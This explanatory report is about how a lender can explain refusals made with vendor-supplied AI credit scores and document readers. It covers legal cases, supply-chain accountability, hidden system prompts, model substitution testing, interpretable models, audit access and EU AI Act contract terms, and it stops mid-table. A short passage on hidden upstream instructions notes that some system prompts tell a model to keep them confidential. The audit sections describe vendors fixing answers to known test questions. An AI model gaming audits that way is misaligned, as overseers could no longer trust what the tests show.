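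The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the trial judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests, so he could challenge any wrong answers. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the scores had carried little or no weight.

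It did restrict how courts could use the scores. The scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must warn them that the method is secret and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

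The outcomes differed mainly because the scores had different effects on the decisions. Houston also argued that its scores were only one factor, but the court did not believe that a hearing officer could disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Loomis could also check more of the information behind his score, because the questions were about him, whereas a teacher's score depended on other teachers' students. The legal stage also mattered, because the Texas court only had to decide whether the teachers had enough evidence for a trial. That court also had the drug-test case as a precedent.

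The Wisconsin court's reasoning is less convincing on secrecy. A defendant who checks the 21 answers still cannot find an error in the formula that turns them into a score, and a judge's later statement that the score made no difference is hard to test. If the score had decided the sentence, the chance to correct the answers would probably not have satisfied the Texas court.

Both cases concern public bodies, so neither determines what a private lender must do. But a lender that refuses everyone below 600 uses its score much as Houston did. The Texas court distinguished between whether the vendor calculated a score correctly from the right data and whether the score measures what it is supposed to. Repayment records help answer the second question, but someone has to be able to recalculate this applicant's 580 to confirm that the vendor calculated it correctly.

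Secrecy is the easiest cause to remove because the information already exists and no new research is needed. A large customer may be able to buy access, and a court or regulator can order the vendor to hand the information over.

### Complexity that defeats the vendor too

Even if the document vendor shares everything it has, its engineers may not be able to explain why the model read 1,900 from a payslip that says 2,400. Nobody wrote a rule that produced the mistake. The model learned to read documents by adjusting an enormous number of weights, and no single weight stands for "monthly income". The engineers can report that the model reads 98% of income figures correctly, but that does not explain why it misread this one.

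A vendor that is hiding something might give the same answer as one that has not investigated. The lender can tell the difference by asking the vendor's engineers for predictions. It describes a set of changes to a payslip, such as moving the income figure to another column or adding a bonus below it, and asks them to write down which ones will cause misreadings. It then makes the documents and runs them through the model. Engineers who predict well but will not say how are withholding what they know. If the engineers predict no better than the lender's own staff, they probably do not understand the model well enough to explain it.

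The lender can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine, on the same payslips and try to explain its mistakes. If the lender cannot explain them even with every weight available, buying the vendor's weights would probably not have helped much.

A deployer cannot use payment or legal demands to get an explanation that nobody has. The EU's highest court has said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining an automated decision, which gives a lender a reason not to use a model that nobody can explain where it will owe an explanation. Research may eventually make large models easier to understand, but for a credit score, a simpler model may be a quicker solution.

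The lender can often avoid this problem with the document reader. It does not need to know why the model misread the payslip if staff can catch the error by comparing 1,900 with the document. But they cannot tell whether 580 is the right score by looking at the applicant. Complexity therefore matters less where people can easily check the output.

### Several suppliers in series

A company in an AI supply chain usually knows who supplies it directly, and sometimes who supplies them, but rarely anyone further away. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". It makes responsibility hard to assign, because the organisation that has to answer for a result may not know who contributed to it. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, most proposed rules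 assume that someone controls the system. Often, though, no single organisation can legitimately be held accountable.

Suppose the lender worries about misread payslips and buys a second document reader to check the first. If both vendors rent the same underlying model, both readers may misread the same payslips, and the lender would take their agreement as confirmation. *AI Supply Chains* calls connections like this, which lie too far upstream for a company to see, "hidden interactions".

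The lender can start by asking each vendor to name its suppliers. Public information will fill only some of the gaps. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. Its search began with 36 large model providers and had no access to private deals, so it could easily have missed a small company that reads payslips.

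*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* examines what happens in hiring, where an employer may combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking algorithm and its own cut-off. It reviews research and three sets of rules, and does not test a system of its own. It identifies four difficulties:

- **Evaluation.** Because the parts may discriminate only in combination, testing them separately can miss the problem.
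- **Attribution.** When someone does find discrimination, nobody can tell which part caused it, because each company sees only its own.
- **Remediation.** The employer has a legal duty to fix the problem but cannot change the vendor's model, and the vendor cannot change the employer's settings.
- **Accountability.** No single company can both see and control enough of the system to make sure that it is fair.

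New York City's law on automated hiring illustrates the last two. It puts all the duties, including an annual bias audit, on employers, but lets vendors decline to take part by citing trade secrets. In one analysis, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

The hiring study argues that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too pessimistic for a lender with two vendors. The lender chooses what goes into the first model and sees what comes out of the second, so it can replace one part at a time. If staff type in the applicant's correct income of 2,400 and her score rises from 580 to 605, the misread payslip caused the refusal. The lender can repeat this test on 200 past applications, including approvals, since the reader may also have overstated some people's incomes. These tests will not show what happened further upstream.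 Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and backups that help manufacturers isolate a fault.

### How errors in explanations grow along the chain

Replacing a wrong figure shows whether it changed the outcome. It does not show whether the vendors' explanations, once combined, describe the whole system correctly. *AI Supply Chains* studies this question with a composite model:

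f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x is the original information about a person, f₁ to fₙ are the upstream models, and h is the last company's own model. For the lender, x includes the payslip, f₁(x) is the income the reader extracts from it, and h is the scoring model. The whole chain, f, produces the applicant's result, but the score vendor can examine only h.

The analysis covers local linear explanations, such as those LIME produces, which estimate how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the score rises by 5 points for every extra 100 of recorded income, so the applicant needs 400 more to get from 580 to 600. Suppose also that the reader leaves out some allowances and records only 80 of every extra 100 on a payslip. The chain rule from calculus multiplies the two slopes, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4 points for every extra 100 of actual pay. She would need to earn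 500 more, so an explanation based on the scoring model alone would set her target too low. When several upstream models feed into the last one, the chain rule multiplies the slopes along each path and adds up the results.

Vendors estimate their slopes from a limited number of test queries, so the slopes contain errors, and multiplying the slopes carries those errors into the combined slope. If three vendors in a row each overstate a slope by 10%, the combined slope is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331 times the true one, or about 33% too high.

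The theorem in *AI Supply Chains* concerns random errors that average out to zero, instead of overstatements that all go the same way. It takes a single line of d models and compares two explanations. One comes from combining each supplier's explanation of its own model, and the other from someone who can examine the whole chain. The expected squared difference between them has this upper limit:

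final error ≤ C^(d−1) × (error furthest upstream) + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the suppliers' estimates are. If C is 2, each additional supplier doubles the contribution of the error furthest upstream, so the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The researchers also show that errors can grow as fast as the limit allows. But the limit grows exponentially only when C is greater than 1. If the models respond weakly and the suppliers estimate carefully enough to bring C below 1, the limit levels off.

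The proof also assumes that the models respond smoothly and that each supplier's error is independent of what happens upstream. Neither assumption fits the lender's document reader very well. Moving a figure to another column might make the reading jump from 2,400 to 1,900, and two vendors that rent the same model could make related mistakes.

The researchers then ran a simulation with branching chains, in which each model could receive outputs from several others. The models were small neural networks, and each artificial input had 12 features. In each of 50 trials, the researchers compared the combined explanation with the whole-chain one for 100 inputs, while varying the chain's depth and width.

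The two explanations became less similar as the chains grew deeper or wider. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Following the combined explanation consistently required a person to change more to reverse the decision, and this gap also widened as the chains grew. In a long chain, an applicant could work on the wrong things and have to do more than necessary.

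The simulation shows that the effect can occur, but provides little evidence of how large it would be for a real lender. The researchers acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic. They say they could even have used untrained networks, because they cared about the explanations, not the accuracy of the predictions. They also used only 50 or 100 queries for each explanation, although they note that a good estimate can take hundreds or thousands. More queries would reduce each supplier's error.

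When the chain is short, the lender can overcome much of this problem by paying for its own tests. It can alter test payslips, send them through both models and see how the final score changes, without relying on either vendor's explanation. The researchers assume that companies will usually avoid this because so many queries could increase their costs by several orders of magnitude, but a lender could still afford it for a disputed refusal. The law can help by making vendors name their suppliers, but no single supplier's documents will show a risk that arises only when the parts run together.

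### Instructions added upstream

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which take priority over what the user sends. The model's developer and the document vendor may add their own instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each company typically sees only the instructions it wrote, and the end user sees none.

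Suppose the document reader lists an applicant's gym membership among her regular outgoings but leaves out her union dues. Nobody at the lender asked for this omission, which may come from an upstream instruction not to repeat sensitive personal data. Under EU law, that includes trade union membership. Her outgoings would look lower than they are, and the lender might offer her a loan she cannot afford.

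Asking the model for its instructions is unreliable because some system prompts include an instruction to keep them confidential. The lender can instead send pairs of bank statements that differ in one line, such as a payment of 20 to a union in one and to a gym in the other. If the model's developer also offers it directly, the lender can send the same pairs to that version. An omission that appears only in the vendor's product suggests that the vendor caused it, though perhaps by retraining the model rather than adding an instruction.

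Neumann and colleagues tested how such instructions affect six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They told each model that its user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and asked it to describe every group. They then measured how much the negativity of each group's description varied with the user's identity. When they stated the identity outright, five of the six models showed more variation if it was in the system prompt than if it was in the user's message. The sixth, GPT-4o mini, showed almost no difference between the two.

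They also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, some of them about financial services. Stating the user's identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than stating it in the user's message did, for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user's identity should not have affected these rankings.

The experiment shows that instructions a user cannot see can change a model's judgement, but it does not show that their position alone is responsible. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could account for some of the difference. The models date from 2024, and the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves, so the results do not show how often real vendors' hidden instructions cause problems. Copying figures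 from a payslip may also be less sensitive to such instructions than describing people is.

This cause should be easy to remove, because a system prompt is text that a company can hand over. A contract or a regulator could require each company to show its layer to an auditor, and Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should include system prompts. However, the document vendor may be unable to show the developer's layer, and the lender has no contract with the developer. The lender could also pay to run an open-weight model itself and write all the instructions.

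### Unannounced changes

A vendor can retrain its model, replace it with a newer one or compress it to save money without changing the product's name. The lender may first notice that its approval rate has changed, or that an old application now gets a different score. But the approval rate can also change because the applicants have changed, and according to the hiring study, employers often cannot tell which has happened. Vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings, so reconstructing a past decision can be impossible.

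This could make the lender's letter to the applicant wrong. If the vendor updated the scoring model after the refusal, tests on the current version would show how it scores her now, not why she got the 580.

Changes between versions can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing. OpenAI labelled these versions with dates, so a careful customer could have known the model had changed, but not that it would do worse on this task.

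Customers may also receive something other than the model they chose. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. It statistically compared each service's repeated answers to the same prompts with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave a different distribution of answers. This does not prove that anyone cheated, because compression or different software settings can also change the output.

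In a 2025 follow-up, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text can miss subtler substitutions, such as a service that sends some requests to a cheaper model. Comparing the probabilities the model gives each piece of text works better, but many services do not provide them.

The lender has no published copy of its vendors' models to compare against. It can instead keep a fixed set of test applications and send them through the system regularly. Because the applications never change, a different result cannot come from a change in the applicants. Suppose it runs 500 of them before and after a suspected update:

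| | Approved after | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved before** | 260 | 40 |
| **Refused before** | 10 | 190 |

Approvals fall from 300 to 270, or from 60% to 54%. McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 450 unchanged cases, squares the difference between the numbers of changes in each direction, and divides by the total number of changes: (40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10) = 18. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a result of 18 or more about twice in 100,000.

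The lender should look at the total number of changed outcomes as well as the net change. If 25 cases had changed in each direction, the approval rate would have stayed at 60% and the McNemar statistic would have been zero, but 50 applications would still have had different outcomes.

That total is hard to interpret if the model's output is partly random. A language model can read the same blurred payslip differently on two attempts, even if nobody has changed anything. The lender should therefore run the 500 cases several times on the same day to find out how many outcomes normally differ. If about 20 usually differ between two runs, a total of 50 suggests that something has changed, but if about 50 usually differ, that total is normal. Even then, a split of 40 to 10 would be suspicious, because random variation should go about equally in both directions. If the split were 25 to 25, only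 the repeat runs could show whether there was anything to investigate.

The lender should also test the two models separately by sending fixed documents to the reader and fixed figures to the scoring model. If the scoring model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single different score shows that something in it has changed. A change that affects one application in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of affecting any in a set of 500, so the lender should include plenty of unusual payslips and poor scans.

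A deployer can often avoid unexpected model changes by paying for access to a fixed version, if the vendor will sell it, and a contract can require notice before a change. The hiring study recommends audits at least every quarter and after each vendor update, and a record of which version was used for each decision. If the lender has that record and the vendor has kept the old model, they can run the applicant's file again on the version used to refuse her.

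## Choosing a model and a level of access

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to investigate, and the lender has the most power to prevent them before it signs a contract. It has four options for each of its two models.

| Option | What the lender can explain | Main cost | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | Every output, exactly, from the model's own arithmetic | Skilled analysts, records of past loans and possibly some accuracy | Whether the inputs are right |
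| A closed model with black-box access | How outputs change when inputs change | A fee per use, and the lender's own testing | The workings, the training data and any failure nobody has tested for |
| A closed model that the lender or an auditor can examine more deeply | The same, plus whatever the examination covers | An audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars | Anything outside the audit, and later changes |
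| An open-weight model that the lender runs | How outputs change, which version and instructions produced them, and some of the internal computation | Hardware and engineers | Usually the training data, and most of the reasons for any one output |

### Models that people can read

With a points-based scorecard, the lender looks up the points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose the score of 580 had come from the scorecard below, which gives five points for every 100 of monthly income.

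| Fact | Her value | Her points | Average points of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1,900 | 95 | 118 |
| Monthly outgoings | 1,100 | 140 | 150 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 165 | 160 |
| Missed payments in two years | None | 180 | 177 |
| **Total** | | **580** | **605** |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost 23 points on income and 10 on outgoings, and did slightly better on the other two facts. The lender can put those reasons in its letter. If she shows that she earns 2,400, staff can replace her 95 points for income with 120 and get a new total of 605 without calling the vendor.

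An algorithm can build a scorecard like this from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five lines about age and past arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and 4 means 95.3%.

An additive model is more flexible, because it replaces the fixed points with curves:

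log-odds of repayment = b + f₁(income) + f₂(outgoings) + f₃(time in job) + …

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50% and higher numbers mean repayment is more likely. The model learns each curve from past loans, so income can matter a great deal between 1,500 and 2,500 and hardly at all above 5,000. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a kind of additive model from Microsoft Research, builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as income and outgoings. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that these contributions explain each prediction exactly, because the model only adds them up.

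Suppose b is 2.0 and the applicant's income contributes −0.6, her outgoings −0.3, the combination of the two a further −0.1, and her time in her job +0.2. The total is 1.2, which means a 77% chance of repayment. Without the −0.6 for income, the total would be 1.8 and the chance of repayment 86%.

These reasons are exact only as descriptions of the model. If income and outgoings usually rise together, several ways of weighting them can predict equally well, so a penalty for outgoings may partly reflect income. A model with 300 curves is also too large to read in practice. The lender must also be able to see the points or curves. Rudin notes that COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it.

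### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. Many post-hoc methods, like LIME, build a simpler imitation of the model and explain that instead. If the imitation were perfect, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of people, nobody can trust the explanation for any particular person. She adds that complicated models often predict no better than simple ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as incomes and payment histories.

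The first argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, because a lender can check each one against the model. For example, it can enter an income of 2,300 and see whether the score reaches 600. Rudin objects that the smallest helpful change may differ between people, and that a counterfactual does not show staff how to weigh facts missing from the model's inputs.

Her second argument rests partly on her own projects. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. In Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by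 hand, so this result is little evidence of how the three rules would compare with the best machine learning.

Newer comparisons mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets and scored them by AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. EBM averaged 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two popular black-box methods that combine many decision trees. EBM's lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. Judging by the averages, all three were nearly tied at about 0.91 on the 24 real ones.

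*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also ranked EBM above XGBoost, but for problems where the model predicts a quantity. Predicting whether someone will default means choosing between categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tried sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found no stable order among them for tasks of this kind, so the lender would have to try several on its own loans.

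But tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables, are now stronger competitors than LightGBM and XGBoost. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and *TabAbax* (2026) both show them leading TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The top model in *TabAbax*, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. If such a model made 10% less error than an EBM on the lender's data, the AUC would rise from 0.91 to about 0.92, which could be worth a lot to a large lender.

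Critics of Rudin can accept that simple models often do well but still argue that the trade-off is sometimes real, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) does. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), the trade-off exists only when the true relationship is complex and the data are plentiful and varied enough to reveal it. A national credit agency with millions of loans might meet these conditions more easily than a lender with 20,000. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that regulators may need to accept models that are harder to explain but perform better, if banks add adequate safeguards.

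Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender can adopt the milder rule today by asking vendors for those figures when it invites bids. Some vendors may resist, because those that charge for each score could lose their income once customers can calculate scores themselves. Building a good interpretable model also takes expertise and computing time, and Rudin accepts that many organisations lack the analysts to do it.

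### Deeper access to a closed model

If the lender buys a closed model, it can ask for more than black-box access, which only lets testers submit inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that these testers have to guess which of a vast number of inputs matter, so they can miss rare failures. They cannot test the parts of a system separately, and may not know whether the model or a filter around it produced an answer. A vendor that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

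Internal access can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which successful tests alone cannot do. The paper's example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Finding no trace of a user's politics in the model's internal state is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of neutral answers. An auditor could similarly check whether the document reader registers applicants' nationality, although the tools might miss it.

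*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and gives good reasons for starting there. Black-box tests show how the system behaves, work on any type of model, and put fewer of the vendor's secrets at risk. A useful next step is to get the probabilities behind each output. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), these let testers estimate performance directly instead of asking the same question many times. If the document reader gave a figure on a payslip a 55% probability of being 1,900 and a 44% probability of being 2,400, the lender could have a member of staff check it.

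A full audit is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most advanced models, and loosely estimates that the lowest would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that level, auditors largely take the company's word and would not detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, which would cost about $1 million or more, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and check that the model they examined is the one in use. An audit of a credit score should be much smaller, but a single lender would still struggle to justify one, so several customers might share the cost.

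Vendors also worry about leaks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, having auditors work at the vendor's offices, or binding them with confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so remote access needs careful design. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site examination but do not consider it feasible for now.

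More recent proposals use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that protects data even from the machine's operator. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the vendor loads its model into this area and the auditor loads the tests. The hardware then runs the tests and certifies the result, so outsiders can confirm which model passed.

Google DeepMind reported a trial of this approach in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The new pilot makes it much harder for a vendor to prepare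 for the test. But the evaluators still only sent prompts and collected responses, so they learned nothing about how the model reached its answers.

The hardware has weaknesses too. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that attackers may extract secrets by measuring its timing or power use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run large models entirely inside such environments, because the models need too much memory and run more slowly there. Google's trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its lighter models.

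*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method better suited to the credit score. In the paper's example, a bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. When the bank refuses a loan, it gives the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. LIME uses random test points, so the bank and the applicant each supply a random number to prevent the bank from choosing points that suit it.

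In tests on three standard datasets, creating a proof for a neural network with standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Such a proof would stop a vendor from scoring people with one model and explaining another. It would not make LIME's approximation more faithful, because a misleading explanation would still pass if it was calculated correctly.

### Running an open-weight model

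If the lender runs an open-weight model itself, it decides when to change versions and writes all the instructions. It can also rerun a disputed payslip on exactly the same model years later.

Choosing an open-weight model gives up some performance. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

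The research group Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap may be wider on tasks that developers could not prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. These figures don't measure how well a model reads payslips, and last year's best model may be good enough for that. The lender can find out by testing each candidate model on the same 500 documents.

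Hardware can be a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes, the memory of about 38 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. By contrast, to use the model online, the developer charges $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If an application takes 10,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer, processing 10,000 applications would cost about $250.

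A lender of this size would therefore choose a much smaller open model or pay another company to host a large one. If it uses a host, it must check that the host runs the published weights, because the Llama study found services whose outputs differed. Smaller models may become more attractive for this work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, and that this will bring more investment in efficient, specialised ones.

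The lender can have a model's weights without having its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI asks for. A few developers release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Without the data, the lender cannot tell whether the model was trained on payslips like its customers', or whether the test documents were in the training data.

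A vendor can also give access to the training data while withholding the weights. EleutherAI, a research organisation, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can examine a private training dataset without receiving a copy. This would be especially useful for the credit score, because the past loans show whom the vendor counted as a defaulter and which kinds of borrower are missing.

### What internal methods can establish

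Researchers have several ways to study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

- **Probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a piece of information in the activations, such as whether the payslip shows 2,400. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not have used it.
- **Activation patching** tests whether the model uses the information. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. Researchers copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to cause the change.
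- **Sparse autoencoders** break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each will correspond to an idea people can name. Tlaie and Farrell consider this one of the most promising techniques, and note that it has worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. But people have to interpret the features and can label them wrongly.
- **Attribution graphs** connect such features into a map of how one prompt led to one answer. They come closest to explaining a single output, but they trace a simplified substitute for the model, so their faithfulness also needs checking.

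All four require access to activations, and most also require specialist programmers. To investigate the misread payslip by patching, the lender would need a nearly identical payslip that the model reads correctly. Even then, the lender might learn only which part of the model carried the error.

The results so far do not support using these methods to explain an individual business decision. Anthropic's researchers, who introduced attribution graphs in 2025, said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a prompt of tens of words could take a few hours, and a bank statement may contain thousands of words.

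Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a related tool that shows which words a model's activations come closest to at each stage. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to draw general conclusions. The researchers then built a simpler tool that included patching and tested it on 61 non-experts, but could not tell whether it taught them more than an existing visual guide did. Both studies were about learning how models work, so they are only indirect evidence about loan officers, who would also have to defend a decision.

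These methods may help sooner with credit scores. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data interpretable, and reports that the network beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. For language models, the most realistic use today is to help engineers find out why a whole class of payslips causes errors.

### The lender's choice for each model

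For the credit score, the lender should choose a readable model and insist on seeing its points or curves, because it owes applicants specific reasons and its staff cannot tell whether a score is right by looking at the applicant. The data are an ordinary table, and on such data readable models have been about as accurate as the usual black boxes.

The lender should still test this before signing, by asking bidders to score the same past loans with a readable model and with their best alternative. If the black box would prevent 12 more defaults a year at 3,000 each, it would save 36,000 a year, but the extra work of validating and explaining it could easily cost that much. If the saving were 2 million, the lender would have a serious reason to consider the black box and could afford to pay for deeper access. If no vendor will reveal its points, the lender could train an EBM on its own loans,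 provided it has enough past defaults to learn from. Meanwhile, it has to explain refusals under the present score, including the 580, using only inputs and outputs.

A closed model with black-box access is a reasonable choice for the document reader. A scorecard cannot read a payslip, and the applicant would learn less from methods that examine the model's internals than from seeing the extracted figure beside her own document. The lender should ask the vendor for a fixed version, the probability of each reading and the place on the page where the model found it. If the vendor refuses to fix the version, or if applicants' documents must stay on the lender's own computers, a small open-weight model would be better, as long as it reads the 500 test documents about as accurately as the closed one.

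## Writing explanation into the contract

The lender has chosen a readable credit score and a closed document reader, and it needs both vendors to keep supplying the information it needs to explain a refusal. It should settle this before signing, because a vendor has less reason to help once the lender depends on its product. For each explanation it owes, the lender can work out what the vendor must supply and write that into the contract.

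| What the lender must explain | Information it needs | Who holds it | Term that secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the applicant: why she scored 580 | The facts that counted, their values and their effect | Score vendor | Reasons with every score |
| To the applicant: which data the lender used | The extracted figure and its place on the payslip | Document vendor | A record of each reading |
| To an applicant who complains a year later | The inputs, outputs and model versions of that day | Both vendors | Logs, fixed versions and help with complaints |
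| To a validator or supervisor: whether the score works | The definition of default, the training data, test results | Score vendor | Documentation, test access and audits |
| To a court or regulator: whether the reasons are true | Enough of the formula to recalculate the score | Score vendor | Confidential disclosure |
| To any of them: whether an error began further upstream | The suppliers' names, versions and instructions | Document vendor and its suppliers | Terms that bind subcontractors |

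### What the law already makes vendors supply

Under Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added AI models to the list of parts. Article 25 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Article 25(4) gives this help to providers, but the lender is normally a deployer. If the score vendor builds its product on another company's model, the vendor can demand that company's cooperation, but the lender cannot. The lender is entitled only to the instructions the vendor must supply under Article 13.

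If the lender becomes a provider by building its own document reader, the amended Article 25(2) would require the underlying tool's original provider to supply, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But that duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should check for such a statement before it buys, because it could end up with a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

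Article 53(1)(b) covers companies that make general-purpose models, such as the one behind the document reader. Since August 2025 they have had to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows an exception for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) makes no such exception for general-purpose models, although a company that downloads free weights seems unlikely to get their developer to sign an agreement.

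Many of the details are in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires model makers that sign to keep each version of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also respond, normally within 14 days, when companies building on the model request further information they need to understand it or comply with the Act. Signatories can still protect their trade secrets when they respond.

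The code's *Model Documentation Form* sorts the information by who may see it. Companies that build on a model learn its intended uses, general architecture, approximate size and types of training data, and how the maker cleaned that data. Only authorities can ask for the reasons behind the main training decisions, the measures against bias or evidence of the model's identity, such as a digital fingerprint. The form has no field for how accurately the model performs a task, or for the reasons behind an individual output, so the lender could not use even a complete form to find out how often the model misreads payslips.

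### Where the information stops

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) traced this information through a hiring system much like the lender's. A language model extracts facts from CVs, and the system compares them with a job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist for a recruiter. The researchers developed their analysis with software and compliance staff at a bank.

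| Who | What they receive | What they may never see |
|---|---|---|
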